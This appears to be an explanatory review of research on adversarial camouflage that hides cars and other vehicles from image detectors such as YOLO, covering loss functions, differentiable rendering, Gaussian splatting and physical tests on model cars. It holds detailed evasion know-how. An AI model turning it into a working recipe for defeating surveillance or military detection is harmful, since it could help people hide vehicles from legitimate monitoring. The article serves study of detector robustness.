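# Adversarial camouflage against aerial, satellite and vehicle detection

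## What is adversarial camouflage, and how does it differ from ordinary camouflage?

Adversarial camouflage is a surface pattern computed to make an image-recognition program miss or mislabel the object carrying it, such as a car, a parked aircraft or a building. The program is usually a detector, which draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a label and a score. The camera still records the object clearly, and a person looking at the same photograph would normally spot it at once.

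Ordinary camouflage makes an object resemble its background. Green and brown paint makes a truck harder to pick out against woodland, but it works badly on snow. An adversarial pattern is designed to disrupt a detector, so its success depends mainly on that detector. During training on labelled photographs, a detector acquires millions of numerical parameters that respond to particular arrangements of colour and edge, and the pattern's designer searches for colours that upset those responses. The result doesn't have to look like trees or asphalt. Dazzle stripes that a crew paints on a truck by eye are not adversarial camouflage, because nobody computed them against a detector.

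Adversarial patterns tend to be vivid. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, point out that a change to a digital image can be too faint for a person to notice, but a change to a physical object must be strong enough for a camera to record. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, observe that designers often set no limit on the size of the change. However, *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes vehicle patterns that combine both kinds of camouflage, imitating the surroundings while also lowering detectors' performance.

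The idea came from work on digital images. Wei and colleagues credit Szegedy and colleagues with discovering in 2014 that small changes to an image's pixels could make a recognition program give the wrong answer. In 2019 Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, printed a pattern about 40 cm square that hid the person holding it from a person detector. Work on vehicles began at about the same time. The earliest vehicle pattern in Wei and colleagues' list, CAMOU, dates from 2018, and the rest date from 2020 to 2022.

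### How a detector works

Much of the research attacks YOLO, a family of fast detectors that Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, call the most widely deployed real-time detectors in industry. Thys and colleagues describe how an early version, YOLOv2, works. Its layers of arithmetic reduce an image to a grid 32 times coarser than the original, and the network predicts five candidate boxes for each grid cell. An image 416 pixels square yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidates, most of which will cover nothing of interest.

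For each candidate box, the detector outputs a position, a width, a height, an objectness score and a set of class scores for "car", "person" and so on. The objectness score is the detector's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the box contains an object of any kind. *YOLOv3* (2018) describes a version of the detector that many camouflage researchers have attacked. Training pushes its objectness score towards 1 for the candidate that best overlaps a real object.

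The software then discards every candidate that scores below a set threshold. Because a single car usually produces several overlapping candidates, a routine called non-maximum suppression next keeps the highest-scoring one and deletes its near-duplicates. According to Jocher and colleagues, most detectors built on convolutional networks, the long-standing design for image software, still need this routine. However, YOLO26 and YOLOv10 can do without it, as can the DETR family, which uses a different design.

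Suppose a detector gives a plain car a score of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5. A camouflage pattern that lowers the score to 0.6 leaves the car's box on the screen, while one that lowers it to 0.4 removes the car from the output. If the operator then lowers the threshold to 0.3, the car reappears, along with any false alarms that score between 0.3 and 0.5.

If a pattern lowers the score of only the best candidate, the detector reports the next-best near-duplicate instead, so the designer has to lower the score of every candidate that covers the car.

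Some detectors have no objectness score. *TACO* (2024), which describes a camouflage method for trucks, notes that YOLOv8 dropped it as redundant and outputs class scores directly. Attacks on such detectors lower the class scores instead, and the threshold works the same way.

### How the pattern is computed

Engineers train a detector by adjusting its parameters until its output matches the labels on the training photographs. A designer uses the same method to compute an adversarial pattern, but keeps the detector's parameters fixed and adjusts the pattern's colours instead.

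Thys and colleagues started with a patch of random colours. They ran the detector over photographs of pedestrians to find the people, pasted the patch onto each person at a fixed place relative to the box, and ran the detector again. The highest objectness score left in the image served as the main part of the loss, the number that the procedure drives down. Working backwards through the network's arithmetic gives a slope for every colour value in the patch, meaning the amount by which the loss would rise if that value went up slightly. Each value then moves a small step against its slope:

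new value = old value − step size × slope

This is gradient descent, and the computer repeats it until the loss stops falling. Using the highest score also deals with the near-duplicates, because once the top candidate's score drops, the next one becomes the highest and the procedure starts to lower that. A car-roof patch in Woo and Lee (2026), *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, measures 200 by 160 pixels, which with three colour channels gives 96,000 numbers to adjust. On a whole car, the colours lie on a curved three-dimensional model, so the computer also has to calculate the slopes through the program that draws the car.

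A pattern that works in one photograph tends to fail in the next if the camera position or light changes. The standard remedy is Expectation Over Transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). At each step, the computer applies a batch of random viewing conditions to the pattern, averages the loss over the batch and adjusts the colours to improve that average. Thys and colleagues rotated their patch by up to 20 degrees, rescaled it, added noise and varied its brightness and contrast. Athalye and colleagues simulated whole objects at different distances, angles and light levels, and also modelled camera noise and colour errors in printing. The image classifier labelled their 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in only 2. It labelled their baseball an espresso, as intended, in 59 of 100.

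Both objects were tested against a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image. Wei and colleagues regard detectors as harder to attack. Athalye and colleagues also found that a pattern generally needs larger, more visible changes to the surface to work under a wider range of conditions.

In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) average a vehicle's results over the camera's pitch, its direction from the car, its distance and the lighting. They criticise earlier methods because a good average can still leave sharp peaks where the camouflage fails. In another invented example, one pattern lowers a car's score to 0.1 from nine directions but leaves it at 0.9 from the tenth, for an average of 0.18. A second pattern gives 0.3 from all ten. The first has the better average, but at a threshold of 0.5 only the second hides the car from all ten directions. Lou and colleagues therefore search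 for the worst conditions during optimisation and work on those. They also point out that the simulated conditions differ from real streets, a problem that no choice of average can fix.

Two penalties keep the pattern within reach of a printer and a camera. The full loss in Thys and colleagues' work, which Woo and Lee still use in nearly the same form seven years later, is:

loss = highest objectness score + α × unprintability + β × roughness

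Unprintability is the sum of each pixel's distance from the nearest printable colour. Roughness, usually called total variation, is the sum of the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. Penalising it discourages fine speckle, which printers reproduce badly and which blurs into an even tone as the camera moves away. Researchers set the weights α and β by trial and error; Woo and Lee use 0.01 and 2.5.

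It is less clear how much the penalties contribute. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, found that the roughness penalty made a negligible difference in digital tests, which is perhaps unsurprising because it is meant for physical use. A patch made with the printability penalty cut a person detector's average precision to 0.25, while one made without it cut precision only to 0.45. This is more surprising, since a constraint should, if anything, weaken an attack. The comparison used only one patch of each kind, so the gap may be due as much to chance in the optimisation as to the penalty.

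### Hiding an object and having it mislabelled

A pattern can make a detector output no box, or it can leave the box in place and change the label. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, call these outcomes object vanishing and miscategorisation. Vanishing usually conceals a vehicle better, since a wrongly labelled box may still draw an analyst's attention to it.

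Which of the two happens depends on the score the designer attacks. Thys and colleagues tried several versions of their patch against YOLOv2 at a threshold of 0.4 and measured recall, the share of people the detector still found. Lowering the objectness score cut recall from 100% to 26%. Lowering only the class score for "person" left recall at 78%, not much below the 87% for a patch of random noise. Attacking the class score also tended to switch the label. When they lowered the product of the objectness and class scores, one patch came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. They expected such a patch to work poorly on detectors whose training data had no teddy bears.

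*TACO* reports a related problem with trucks. The detector missed the truck but identified parts of the pattern as other objects. To address this, *TACO* uses a loss that lowers the score of any box over the truck, whatever its label.

### How researchers measure success

The most common measure is AP@0.5, average precision at an overlap of one half. A detector's box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. For example, a box the same size as the true box can be shifted sideways by up to a third of its width and still count. The evaluator ranks all the detector's boxes by score and goes down the list, calculating at each point the share of boxes so far that are correct (precision) and the share of real objects found (recall). AP@0.5 is the precision averaged over all levels of recall. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a lower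 value means a stronger attack.

AP@0.5 depends on how detections rank by confidence, so an operator cannot use it to determine whether the detector will miss a given car at a given confidence threshold. If every car's score fell from 0.9 to 0.6 and no false alarm scored above 0.6, AP@0.5 would not change.

Attack success rate, another measure, is the percentage of objects found before the attack that the detector no longer finds correctly after it. *FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that covers a car's whole body, where earlier methods used flat patches. It reports P@0.5, the percentage of correct detections, which is not comparable with AP@0.5. Woo and Lee measure the average fall in the objectness score, which can rank attacks differently from mean average precision, which is closely related to AP@0.5. In their digital tests, strips laid around a car cut the objectness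 score by 86% and left a mean average precision of 0.07, while one roof patch cut the score by only 54% but left a mean average precision of 0.04.

In the same experiment, the figure was 0.56 with no patch and 0.20 with a control patch of random colours on the roof. Most of the drop seen with the optimised roof patches could therefore have come from covering the roof with anything.

A result also depends on what the designer knew about the target detector. In a white-box test, the designer has the detector's internal parameters, which gradient descent needs. In a black-box test, the designer lacks them and commonly computes the pattern on a different detector, hoping it will transfer (also work on the target). Bagley and colleagues tested the 2019 patch of Thys and colleagues on several detectors, again digitally. Average precision fell to 0.25 on YOLOv2, the detector the patch was made for,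 and to 0.33 on a small version of YOLOv5. On the largest YOLOv5 it was still 0.81, compared with 0.88 for random noise.

### Kinds of test, from least to most realistic

1. In digital pasting, software lays the pattern over an existing photograph. Thys and colleagues' recall figures come from tests of this kind. For the printed patch they offered video footage and the judgement that it seemed to work quite well.
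2. In simulation, a program draws a patterned 3D car in a virtual scene, often with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Wang and colleagues tested across many simulated angles and distances in this way.
3. In a scale-model test, the pattern goes onto a toy or model vehicle in front of a real camera. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) took a pattern from CARLA to a 1:18 model car and reports success rates of 66% to 73%, depending on the type of detector. The paper puts the decline from simulation down mainly to CARLA's scenes, which did not match the real ones.
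4. In a full-size test, the pattern goes on or beside a real vehicle. The order of merit can change at this point. Woo and Lee's strips around the car lowered the objectness score most in digital tests, but a printed roof patch did better in aerial footage of real cars, in results that they credit to an earlier study.
5. In operational use, the pattern meets a working surveillance system. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, who review attacks on the surveillance of people, argue that success on single frames says little here. A system that follows its targets over time can recover one that drops out of a frame, and a thermal camera may record what a pattern conceals in visible light.

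There is less evidence for the later items in this list, partly because real-world evaluation is, in Nguyen and colleagues' words, "exceptionally costly". Bagley and colleagues criticise physical tests as often unsystematic, and papers for presenting isolated successes without an objective measure. They built a more controlled test using life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities and a screen that displayed one patch after another, at distances of 2 to 9 metres. The patches generally had less effect at greater distances, but the decline was erratic, with large spikes. They also ran physical tests against detectors that the patches had not been designed for, but omitted the figures because the results were "not good enough to be reported".

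## How is a pattern for a whole car computed?

Thys and colleagues could paste their patch straight onto photographs because a person can hold a flat pattern towards the camera. A car has no side that faces every camera. A sticker on a door shows its full width only to a camera directly opposite. It appears half as wide from 60 degrees to one side, and it disappears once the camera moves round past the bumper. A sticker on the roof is foreshortened near street level, where a camera 5 degrees above the horizontal records only about 9% of its true length along the line of sight. A camera circling the car therefore soon records an almost ordinary car.

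Covering more of the car's body helps, but coverage isn't the only factor. For their 2021 method, FCA, Wang and colleagues took an older pattern that had covered only the bonnet, roof and doors, and recomputed it for the whole body. In simulation, the detector YOLOv5 correctly found an unpainted car in 92% of images, the partly covered car in 73% and the fully covered car in 61%. With FCA's own full-body pattern, it found the car in 32%. Wang and colleagues attribute this further drop to a loss function better suited to detectors, since the older method was aimed mainly at classifiers.

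### The car as a mesh and a texture

To compute a pattern for a curved body, the designer needs to know which part of the pattern will appear at each pixel of the camera image, for every camera position. This requires a 3D model of the car with a mesh, which is a shell of small flat triangles that gives the shape, and a texture, which is an image holding the surface colours. A UV map links the two by giving each corner of each triangle a pair of coordinates, u and v, on the texture, as though someone had cut the car's skin into pieces and laid them flat.

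A program called a renderer then draws the car from a chosen position. Ordinary renderers, including Unreal Engine 4, on which the CARLA simulator runs, output only a picture. Gradient descent also requires information about how each pixel would change if a given texture colour changed, which a differentiable renderer provides. The calculation is fairly simple when the mesh and camera are fixed. If a pixel takes 70% of its colour from one point of the texture and 30% from the next, the slope for that pixel is split between the two points in the same proportions.

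### One step of the optimisation

FCA shows the procedure in its basic form. Its training set contains 12,500 images of a car in CARLA, each with a record of where the camera stood. At each step the computer picks a small batch of these images. For each one, the renderer draws the car with the current texture from the recorded camera position, so that the new car points the same way as the one in the scene. A separate network marks the pixels that belong to the original car, producing a mask *m* that equals 1 on the car and 0 elsewhere. The software then puts the new car in place of the old one:

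composite image = *m* × rendered car + (1 − *m*) × original scene

The detector, here YOLOv3, runs on the composite, and the computer works out the loss. The slopes then travel backwards through both programs:

slope for a texture colour = sum over pixels of (change in loss per change in pixel) × (change in pixel per change in texture colour)

The detector supplies the first factor and the renderer supplies the second. The computer then moves each texture colour slightly against its slope and goes on to the next batch. FCA starts from random noise and runs through the training set five times. Each image gives slopes only for the surfaces visible in it, so other images are needed to adjust the colours on the far side of the car.

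In R-PGA, Lou and colleagues write down the goal that most of these methods share:

minimise over textures *T*: E [ detection loss of *T* at (pitch, azimuth, distance, lighting) ]

Pitch is the camera's angle above the horizontal, and azimuth is its direction around the car. E is the average over many sampled conditions, as in Expectation Over Transformation.

Wang and colleagues build their detection loss from three scores that YOLOv3 outputs, and add the usual penalty on roughness:

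loss = 0.05 × overlap + 1.0 × objectness + 0.5 × "car" score + 1.0 × roughness

The overlap term measures how well the predicted box matches the true one. Lowering it shifts or shrinks the box until it no longer counts as a correct detection. Used alone against YOLOv5, the overlap term reached 91% attack success, the "car" score 83% and objectness only 46%. Thys and colleagues had found roughly the opposite when hiding people from YOLOv2, where objectness did far better than the class score, so probably no single score is the right target in general. Against Faster R-CNN, a detector of a different design, the overlap term alone reached only 56%. The full loss reached 88% on YOLOv5 and 72% on Faster R-CNN.

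### Renderers without gradients, and renderers without shadows

The earliest method, CAMOU (2018), had no differentiable renderer, so its designers could not pass gradients through the simulator. According to *ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023), they instead used a clone network, a second neural network that learned to imitate the whole process of rendering the painted car and running the detector on it. They could pass gradients through the clone, but its errors become errors in the pattern. A method from 2020 avoided gradients and searched for a pattern with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidates and keeps the best. Both methods produced a small pattern and repeated it across the car.

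FCA replaced the clone with a true but crude differentiable renderer. It used its own light source and did not reproduce the scene's shadows and reflections, so the car looked pasted in. This affected detection when Suryanto and colleagues transferred the FCA pattern fully into Unreal Engine 4, where the detector found a car that it had missed in FCA's original pictures.

DTA (2022), an earlier method by the same group, returned to a learned network. Unlike CAMOU's clone, this network imitates only the renderer, including shadows and reflections, and DTA uses the real detector alongside it. *ACTIVE* uses a refined version of the network, which takes a texture and a simulator image of a car and outputs the same car with that texture in the same light. After training on cars in nine colours, it reproduced 50 random colours with a structural similarity of 0.985, where 1 means an identical image.

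### UV mapping against triplanar mapping

A UV map is specific to one model of car. A texture computed for a saloon will not fit a van, because the van's surface unwraps into different pieces. To avoid this problem, DTA projected a repeated square pattern onto the vehicle, but its simple projection was inaccurate on curved surfaces.

*ACTIVE* uses triplanar mapping instead. The software projects the same square tile from three perpendicular directions, roughly the side, the front and above. Each point on the body takes its colour mainly from the projection it faces most directly. The calculation needs only the position and slant of the surface, which the software can extract from a depth image, so nobody has to flatten the car's surface into a 2D map. Suryanto and colleagues optimised one tile on five car models together and tested it on five others. The tile measures 64 by 64 pixels, so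 there are 12,288 numbers to adjust.

However, the tile may not land on the real car exactly where it landed in training. *ACTIVE* partly addresses this by randomly shifting and rescaling the projection during training, so that the pattern tolerates some misplacement. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) raises this problem, and its method, RAUCA, returns to UV mapping to try to remove the misplacement. A single tile is better suited to a mixed fleet, and a fitted pattern to a known vehicle.

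RAUCA also found that earlier UV methods, including FCA, had never optimised the UV map itself. They optimised a small block of colours for each triangle, then stretched and reshaped the blocks into a printable map, which lost some of the effect. Zhou and colleagues extended the renderer so that gradients reached the map directly. But the renderer filled each block by looking up nearby points on the map, and it missed many points, which kept their random starting colours. RAUCA instead goes through every point on the map and spreads its colour over the nearest cells of the block. A clear pattern now fills most of the finished map, which previously looked mostly like noise.

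Their other addition was weather. A network called an environment feature extractor takes the simulator's image of the car and produces two maps. The software multiplies the rendered car by one map and adds the other, pixel by pixel. Multiplying can darken a shaded panel, for example, and adding can lay a pale haze over it. The training images cover 16 conditions, which combine four sun heights with four fog densities. In the first version of RAUCA, also from 2024, two of the four sun positions were below the horizon and both gave darkness, so Zhou and colleagues replaced one of them and adjusted another. They also changed the simulated surface from car paint to sticker material, because they would use stickers on physical models.

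*Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method that takes its patterns from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. According to the journal version, the method varies lighting, material and viewpoint inside the 3D renderer. Many methods instead edit brightness or contrast after rendering. Such edits treat the car as flat, since they cannot darken one door and leave the bonnet bright.

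### When viewpoints pull in different directions

By 2025 the renderers were good enough for researchers to turn their attention to the gradients. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method usually called GCAC, identifies two faults that affect any pattern trained on many views.

A car far from the camera covers few pixels, and the renderer samples the texture only where those pixels fall. Suppose a door takes up 200 by 200 points on the texture but only 40 by 40 pixels in the image. If each pixel samples one point, only 1,600 of the 40,000 points, or 4%, receive a slope. A distant view therefore changes scattered dots on the door instead of changing it evenly, as a close view does. GCAC copies the slope of each sampled point to the nearest unsampled points within a set radius. If the radius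 is too large, it copies slopes onto parts of the texture where they don't belong.

The other fault is conflict. A colour change that hides the car from the left may expose it from the front, and when the computer averages the two slopes they partly cancel. Two nearly identical views cause the reverse problem and count double. GCAC sorts the views in a batch by their loss, hardest first, and then removes from each view's slopes whatever lies along the directions of the views before it. For two views with slopes *g*₁ (harder) and *g*₂ (easier), the second becomes:

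*g*₂′ = *g*₂ − (*g*₂·*g*₁ / |*g*₁|²) × *g*₁

In an invented example, a texture has only two colour values, and the loss has slopes (2, 0) for the harder view and (−1, 1) for the easier view. Their plain average is (0.5, 0.5), and a small step against it lowers the harder view's loss by 1 unit and leaves the easier view's loss unchanged. GCAC changes the easier view's slopes to (0, 1), which makes the average (1, 0.5). This resolves the conflict in favour of the harder view, because the same step multiplier now lowers its loss by 2 units but raises the easier view's loss by 0.5.

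In simulation, against the detector used for training, the unpainted car had an AP@0.5 of 0.90. A basic version of the method lowered this to 0.118. Adding the treatment of conflicts gave 0.086, copying slopes to neighbouring points gave 0.035, and both together gave 0.022. The distance fault was evidently more damaging than the conflicts, which is perhaps surprising given how much attention viewpoints usually receive. The two repairs add only about 0.026 seconds to a step that takes 0.116 seconds.

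These figures depend heavily on the test conditions. When Lou and colleagues ran GCAC against the same type of detector, on images that included steeper camera angles, longer distances and more kinds of weather, the detector's AP@0.5 was 0.12. It was only 0.53 for the unpainted car, so the detector already performed poorly on these images without camouflage. Figures from different papers therefore can't be compared, even when both papers use CARLA and YOLOv3.

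Later in 2025, the same team addressed much the same faults by other means in *Gradient-Reweighted Adversarial Camouflage for Physical Object Detection Evasion* (GRAC; Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025). GRAC gives the views different weights so that their updates work together. It smooths the texture by pooling, which combines neighbouring values, to even out the patchy updates. It also models how light interacts with the car. The supplement compares reweighting with a greedy procedure that updates the texture for one view at a time. The greedy procedure could make the loss swing up and down, while reweighting lowered it more smoothly and to a lower final level.

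Some views stay difficult however the gradients are handled. In GCAC's tests, AP@0.5 was zero at every camera pitch of 15 degrees or more, but 0.125 with the camera level with the car. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the tyres, which the texture does not cover and which are plainly visible from low down. The trend is stronger for the older methods, with AP@0.5 at ground level of 0.65 for *ACTIVE* and 0.93 for FCA.

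### Rebuilding a real scene from photographs

All the methods so far learn from a simulator's cars and streets. *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the simulator with photographs of the actual target. Its method, PGA, uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a very large number of soft-edged ellipsoids, each with a position, size, orientation, opacity and colour. To draw a view, the software projects the ellipsoids onto the image plane and blends them. The software starts with a rough cloud of points estimated from the photographs and adjusts the ellipsoids until the drawn views match the photographs. The whole process is differentiable, and nobody has to build a mesh by hand. For a full-size Golf Sportsvan, the team flew a drone around the car and took 282 frames from the video.

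Splatting causes problems that a mesh doesn't have. Some ellipsoids end up beneath the car's surface, where they are hidden from one angle but visible from another, so PGA adds a penalty that draws them onto the surface. An ellipsoid's colour can also vary with viewing direction, which helps reproduce reflections but lets the optimiser give one patch of bodywork a different colour for each camera. A printed sticker can't do this, so PGA adjusts only the part of the colour that stays the same in all directions.

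Before adjusting the pattern, PGA also adds faint noise to the background to help the detector find the car. It stops adding noise once the detector succeeds or it reaches a step limit, then improves the pattern against this harder background. This is meant to rule out patterns that work only against particular backgrounds. Against Faster R-CNN, the detector used for training, PGA reduced AP@0.5 to 0.04 in simulation, compared with 0.08 and 0.10 for two reduced versions of the method.

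To handle different angles, Lou and colleagues work through the viewpoints one at a time, moving on as soon as the detector misses the car or a step limit is reached. This is similar to the greedy updating that did poorly in GRAC's supplement, although the limit should stop any one view from dominating. The method still worked least well at low angles, with a score of 0.21 at a pitch of 20 degrees and below 0.05 from 30 degrees upwards.

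To keep the comparison fair, these simulated tests used a scene that PGA had rebuilt from CARLA images. They measure how well the optimisation works, but only tests with physical cars can show what real photographs contribute.

### Separating the paint from the light

A photograph records the colour of a surface and the light falling on it as a single value. Suppose a matt door panel has a brightness of 0.2 in the picture. It could be dark paint that reflects 20% of full daylight, or pale paint that reflects 80% of a light one quarter as strong. Under the same light, the pale paint would be four times as bright as the dark paint. PGA cannot distinguish the two paints from the photographs, so it cannot train a pattern for light that was absent from them.

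R-PGA (2026) gives each ellipsoid a set of physical properties in place of a finished colour. The main one is albedo, the surface's own colour independent of any lighting. The others are roughness, how metallic the surface is and the direction it faces. The renderer then calculates the light that reaches the camera:

light towards the camera = sum over incoming directions of (surface response × incoming light × cosine of the angle between that direction and the perpendicular to the surface)

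The incoming light comes mostly from an environment map, a panoramic image of the surroundings used as the light source. The rest is an estimate of light that has bounced off other surfaces. Lou and colleagues can draw the same car under a different sky by swapping the environment map. The optimiser changes only the albedo, which is the part a printer can reproduce. Because albedo is the same from every side, this also avoids the problem of direction-dependent colours.

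Separating surface colour from lighting failed when it was tried on a whole street. The edges of the scene appear in too few photographs, and errors in shape and lighting there made each other worse until the reconstruction failed. R-PGA therefore rebuilds only the car in 3D, using plain stickers on the real vehicle to mark the area that the pattern will cover. For the background, it uses an image-translation network, trained on 21,600 pairs of CARLA images, to repaint the original photograph to suit the new lighting. The R-PGA paper criticises CARLA for differing from the real world, so training on its images is somewhat inconsistent, though an error in the background probably does less harm than an error on the car.

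### The average view and the worst view

The methods all optimize an average over all conditions, and this objective has a weakness that better rendering cannot fix. Lou and colleagues mapped the results of three earlier methods by pitch and azimuth and found that all three failed at similar angles. They attribute this to the car's shape and its uncovered parts, and argue that easy views dominate early training and lead to a pattern that works poorly from hard ones.

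The uneven pattern invented in the previous section, which scores 0.1 from nine directions and 0.9 from the tenth, shows how this happens. If a small colour change lowered each of the nine scores by 0.01 and raised the tenth by 0.05, the total would fall by 0.04, so a procedure that minimises the average would keep the change. The car would then be easier to find from the tenth direction, though it was already hidden from the other nine.

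Ideally the computer would minimise the loss in the worst condition, but finding that condition afresh at every step would take far too long. R-PGA uses a substitute called Hard Physical Configuration Mining. It divides the range of pitches, azimuths, distances and lighting into bins and keeps a difficulty score *s* for each. After each visit to a bin, the score becomes half its old value plus half the current loss. The probability of choosing bin *i* next is:

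P(*i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ/τ) / sum over *j* of exp(*s*ⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the choice favours difficult bins. Every score starts at 10, well above a typical loss, which steers the computer towards bins it has not yet tried. With τ = 1, a bin with one visit and a loss of 0.5 has a score of 5.25, and an unvisited bin, still at 10, is more than 100 times as likely to be chosen.

Lou and colleagues prove that sampling in this way amounts to gradient descent on the log-sum-exp of the losses *L*:

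*J* = τ × log( sum over *i* of exp(*L*ᵢ/τ) )

The slope of *J* is the average of the individual slopes weighted by P(*i*), so difficult conditions count for more. *J* is never below the worst loss and never exceeds it by more than τ × log *M*, where *M* is the number of bins. Lowering *J* therefore lowers an upper bound on the worst loss. The proof assumes that the scores equal the current losses, but the procedure uses running averages, so the equivalence is approximate.

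How much this helps depends on τ, as the two invented patterns show:

| | Average loss | *J* at τ = 1 | *J* at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 from nine directions, 0.9 from one | 0.18 | 2.52 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 from all ten directions | 0.30 | 2.60 | 0.53 |

At τ = 0.1, *J* clearly favours the even pattern, as the worst loss would. At τ = 1, it favours the uneven pattern, as the average loss does. The preference switches at about τ = 0.4.

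R-PGA sets τ to 1. If each loss is a single confidence score between 0 and 1, this setting favours the worst directions only mildly. The tenth direction would receive 20% of the samples, compared with 10% under uniform sampling. With only ten bins, the gap of τ × log *M* between *J* and the worst loss could be 2.3, which exceeds the whole range of the scores. Doubling the tenth direction's weight would still change the outcome in the example of the small colour change. The harm to that direction would now count for 0.0099 and the benefit to the other nine for 0.0080, so the computer would reject the change.

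Some older methods already gave more weight to directions with high detection scores, perhaps unintentionally. *ACTIVE* takes the highest detection score *n* among boxes that closely match the car, whatever their class, and uses −log(1 − *n*) as its loss. RAUCA applies the same formula to a similar score. The slope of this function is 1/(1 − *n*), which is 10 at a score of 0.9 and about 1.1 at a score of 0.1. In the invented example, the tenth direction would carry as much weight as the other nine combined, which is more than R-PGA's sampling gives it at τ = 1.

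The results support R-PGA's design as a whole better than they support this part of it. In simulation, the full method lowered the AP@0.5 of YOLOv3, the detector used for training, to 0.023. The score rose to 0.065 without the weighting towards hard conditions, 0.068 without the repainted backgrounds and 0.082 without the separation of paint from light. All three reduced versions did worse on this detector than the older PGA, which scored 0.032, but better than PGA on average over six detectors.

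These scores are averages, so they are a poor test of a technique meant to improve the worst case. Lou and colleagues also plot the loss over pitch and azimuth, and R-PGA's surface is lower and flatter than those of the other methods. But each point on that surface is a mean over the weather, the distance and six detectors, so a failure in one combination, such as low sun at 15 metres, might not be visible.

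## Do the patterns work on physical cars?

Most of the physical evidence comes from toy cars. In March 2026 Lou and colleagues printed R-PGA and five earlier patterns as stickers and put them on a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5. They took about 1,200 photographs of each pattern, covering all sides of the car at pitches of 30 and 60 degrees, distances of 20 to 50 cm, and three light levels. They ran YOLOv3 on the photographs, which made this a white-box test for R-PGA. The table gives the detector's AP@0.5.

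| Pattern | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpainted | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.917 | 0.913 |
| DTA | 0.787 | 0.804 | 0.907 | 0.833 |
| GRAC | 0.614 | 0.450 | 0.816 | 0.627 |
| GCAC | 0.635 | 0.235 | 0.815 | 0.562 |
| RAUCA (later version) | 0.361 | 0.221 | 0.453 | 0.345 |
| ACTIVE | 0.347 | 0.243 | 0.396 | 0.328 |
| R-PGA | 0.303 | 0.185 | 0.364 | 0.284 |

R-PGA cut the detector's average precision by about two thirds, so the pattern still works when printed. Lou and colleagues name RAUCA as its closest competitor, with a margin of 0.061, but ACTIVE, from 2023, came within 0.044.

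All six patterns did worst in low light, where DTA had almost no effect. GCAC was slightly ahead of ACTIVE in normal light but far behind it in low light, so testing only in normal light would have reversed their order.

Simulation predicted these results poorly. DTA did better than ACTIVE in Lou and colleagues' simulated tests, lowering YOLOv3's score to 0.193 versus 0.346. On the toy car, ACTIVE worked well and DTA barely worked. The detector's score with R-PGA was 0.023 in simulation and 0.284 on the toy car, although the detector also scored far lower on the unpainted car in simulation.

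The comparison had no ordinary vivid sticker as a control. DTA is a rough substitute because it also covers the car in a vivid pattern. The detector still found the car with DTA on it, so vivid colours alone are probably not enough to hide a toy car from YOLOv3, though one failed pattern is weak evidence.

### What a sticker on a toy leaves out

At a scale of 1:24, distances of 20 to 50 cm correspond to 4.8 to 12 metres from a real car, and pitches of 30 and 60 degrees would put the camera roughly 2.4 to 10 metres above it. The pitch from a camera 3 metres up a pole to a car 12 metres away is only about 14 degrees, and from a camera in another car it is almost zero. The test therefore omitted the low angles at which several of these methods had done worst in simulation.

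Other teams have worked at even shorter range. Zhou and colleagues put RAUCA and its competitors on 1:12 models and report photographing them from 5 and 10 cm, equivalent to 0.6 and 1.2 metres from a full-size car. A 1:12 Audi E-Tron is about 40 cm long and would hardly fit in a phone photo taken from 5 cm away, so they may have measured the distance in some other way. The team took 4,032 photographs of seven cars, or 576 per car, in sunlight, shadow and darkness.

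Longer distances would be easy to imitate, since 50 metres from a real car corresponds to only about 2 metres from a 1:24 toy. But haze and the background don't shrink with the toy. An 8 cm leaf beside a 1:24 car looks nearly 2 metres long. A camera focused at 20 cm also blurs the background far more than one focused at 5 metres.

A sticker on a toy car differs from a full-size wrap. At 1:24 scale, a block of colour 1 cm wide on a real door shrinks to 0.4 mm, so the results depend on the printer as much as on the pattern. Li and colleagues printed the stickers for their 1:24 Audi Q5 on an ordinary HP colour printer, citing limits of money and time, and took 100 photographs per pattern. Their pattern lowered the AP@0.5 of Faster R-CNN only to 0.529, and they report that the other patterns performed poorly against that detector. On a real car, fitters stretch the film over wheel arches and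 cut it at door gaps, and both shift the pattern.

Toy and real cars also differ in gloss. Suryanto and colleagues found in simulation that reflections from metallic bodywork can hide a texture. The 1:18 test in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* used matte film, which avoids much of the glare from glossy car paint. Real cars also collect dirt and scratches, which a fresh print on a test toy doesn't have.

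The cameras used in these tests also differ from roadside cameras. Li et al. and Zhou et al. photographed stationary objects from nearby with recent smartphones, while a roadside camera records moving cars and may compress its video heavily. Many roadside cameras also switch to infrared at night, and two inks that look different in daylight may look the same in infrared.

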